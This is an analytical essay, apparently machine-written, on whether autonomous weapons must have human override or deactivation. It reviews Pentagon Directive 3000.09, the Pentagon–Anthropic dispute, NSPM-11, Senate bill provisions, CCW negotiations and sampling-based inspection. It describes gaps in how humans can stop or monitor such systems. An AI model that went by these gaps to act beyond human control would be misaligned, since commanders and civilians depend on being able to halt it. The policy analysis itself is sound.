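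The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing the targets, the area and the hours before launch. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If "in the loop" means approving each attack, the directive does not require it, and it describes how officials may approve weapons that work without a human in that role.

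The first of several clauses that bear on stopping a weapon requires it to finish its attacks within limits of time and area, or else stop or get operator input. The limits need only be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The Department of Defense's 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe. Neither version gives a figure, so a month-long hunt for warships would comply if the commander intended it. But the clause does help when a weapon is out of contact, because a submersible whose time has run out cannot get operator input and so has to stop attacking. Deveraux described American policy as requiring such a weapon to return to base or destroy itself, which goes further than the clause does.

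The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not pick new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 text has no equivalent, but it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure". Under it, designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, though the text adds that minimising them does not mean "never engaging targets". The old rule would not have covered the twelve island drones, because it applied only to weapons whose targets an operator selects.

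The directive comes closest to requiring an override in its clause on controls and displays, which must give trained operators "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate system functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, add that the military should be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither passage sets a time limit for stopping a system or requires a link that would let a distant operator carry out the procedure. A drone with an off switch that works only on deck could arguably satisfy the first passage.

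The directive also exempts some weapons with an override from senior review. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons do not need this approval if they defend bases, crewed ships or deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The island drones would not qualify, because they hunt boats. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver during a crisis, when an untested weapon is also most dangerous.

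Before fielding a weapon that needs the review, the officials must check that its deactivation procedures are clear and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. These checks happen only inside the Pentagon, so a foreign government can read the directive but has no way to learn how a particular drone performed in its tests.

### The Anthropic dispute and NSPM-11

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, over limits on how the military could use it. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not make the government's military decisions. In February the Pentagon rejected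 Anthropic's conditions and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

The company did not object to military work in general. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran.

Anthropic's contract condition could keep its software out of a weapon but, unlike an override, could not stop an attack that had already begun. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, would go further by having a company bar its software from systems that attack targets "without appropriate human control over each engagement". This is stricter than Directive 3000.09. In a crisis, such limits could mean fewer unreliable weapons near the island, but only if no competitor sold the navy what the first company refused to sell. The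 Pentagon's worry is also reasonable, because a commander who discovers halfway through a confrontation that a supplier objects to the mission has one more source of command uncertainty.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, takes the Pentagon's side on this. It orders national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this clause as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute.

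The wording about approval is ambiguous. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* takes it to mean that a supplier may disable a system if the government agrees first. On a stricter reading, approval applies only to modifications, and a supplier is not allowed to have the means to disable a system. Neither reading affects the military's own override. If a manufacturer discovered a dangerous fault in hundreds of the navy's drones at once, the navy could ask it to shut them all down under the looser reading, but would need its own means of doing so under the stricter one.

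The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's other policies, including a requirement that military AI be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An override is the obvious way to do that in a crisis. But the definition sets no deadline, so a software correction sent a week after the first mistaken attack would also qualify.

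Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast in its update and take people out of decisions to kill. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy could be outdated within six months and that the United States had to be able to respond to its adversaries' new weapons. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by requiring human judgment by law.

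Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance with the memorandum, because part of it is in a classified annex and the ban on suppliers' switches depends mainly on contracts that the public may never see. Even the government would struggle to prove that complicated software it has bought contains no hidden way to disable it.

### The Senate's provisions

The clearest demand for an override is in the Senate's draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. The weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, without which an operator has no reason to use the switch. Separately, the bill would forbid AI to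 decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Read literally, the bill's requirement for manual control would be difficult to meet for any weapon that operates out of contact, because nobody can take control of a submersible, for example, that cannot receive signals. The Pentagon might argue that an expiry time is a sufficient fail-safe, and the bill's effect on the most dangerous weapons would depend on whether that argument was accepted.

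Verification would be better than under the directive, though still domestic. Weapons would record the data and logic behind each choice of target, much like Altmann and Sauer's "glass boxes". The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would have to report incidents to Congress. Records of near misses are especially useful because a successful veto leaves no wreckage to investigate. But the office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

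The committee had approved the bill, but it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it. The House and Senate must agree on the same text before the president can sign it into law.

### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By late 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. It calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This provision closely follows the Pentagon's ethical principles. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections, so states that endorse it do not have to show anyone that their weapons have an override.

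Other governments and alliances use vaguer language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight", NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states called for in September 2025. An override switch could help meet any of these standards, but so could careful planning before launch.

The most detailed international text comes from Geneva, where states have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. By December 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had provisionally agreed on the wording in its *Rolling text* (2025). Under that wording, states should make sure that such weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that they destroy, deactivate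 or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody could stop would comply as long as it had a timer. Communication links often fail, so a timer may be more dependable than a remote override, but it cannot respond to a ceasefire agreed after the weapon is launched.

The draft also says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and that states should limit its targets, duration, area and number of attacks. Limiting the number of attacks is valuable in a crisis. If each island drone could attack only once without further permission, a faulty drone would sink one fishing boat rather than six, even if its operator were asleep.

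These elements came under pressure as the experts' mandate ran out. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures on human control in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch, in a statement on 1 September titled *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the points worth keeping. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, their chair said in a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, Türkiye said that the text creates no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

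These negotiators mainly want to protect civilians and people who are wounded or surrendering, which is different from preventing an unplanned war. The ICRC, for instance, would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That limit would protect the fishermen at the island but still let the drones sink warships.

In November the convention's members met to decide what to do with the experts' work. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a result, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.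 The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The decision does not yet require an override. Even if the 2025 wording becomes a treaty, each state would do its own checking. Governments would review the legality of their own weapons, investigate their own incidents and share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. An autonomous incidents agreement would be easier to monitor, because it would govern behaviour the other side can see.

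### What an inspector could check

Suppose two governments did agree to inspections. An inspector could pick a drone at random, have it start a mock attack, send a stop order and time the result. If a navy had 100 drones and 10 of them had no working override, testing 10 would expose at least one of the faulty ones about two times in three:

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 67 per cent

Testing 20 would raise this to about 90 per cent. The tests would be best at finding a missing receiver or a broken circuit. They would also make the navy's own leaders less likely to rely on a switch that does not work, which may be the greater benefit.

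Inspections would reveal much less about how the navy intends to use its drones. The inspected drones might run different software a week later. Their operators might have orders to ignore fishing nets, or might each be watching twenty screens.
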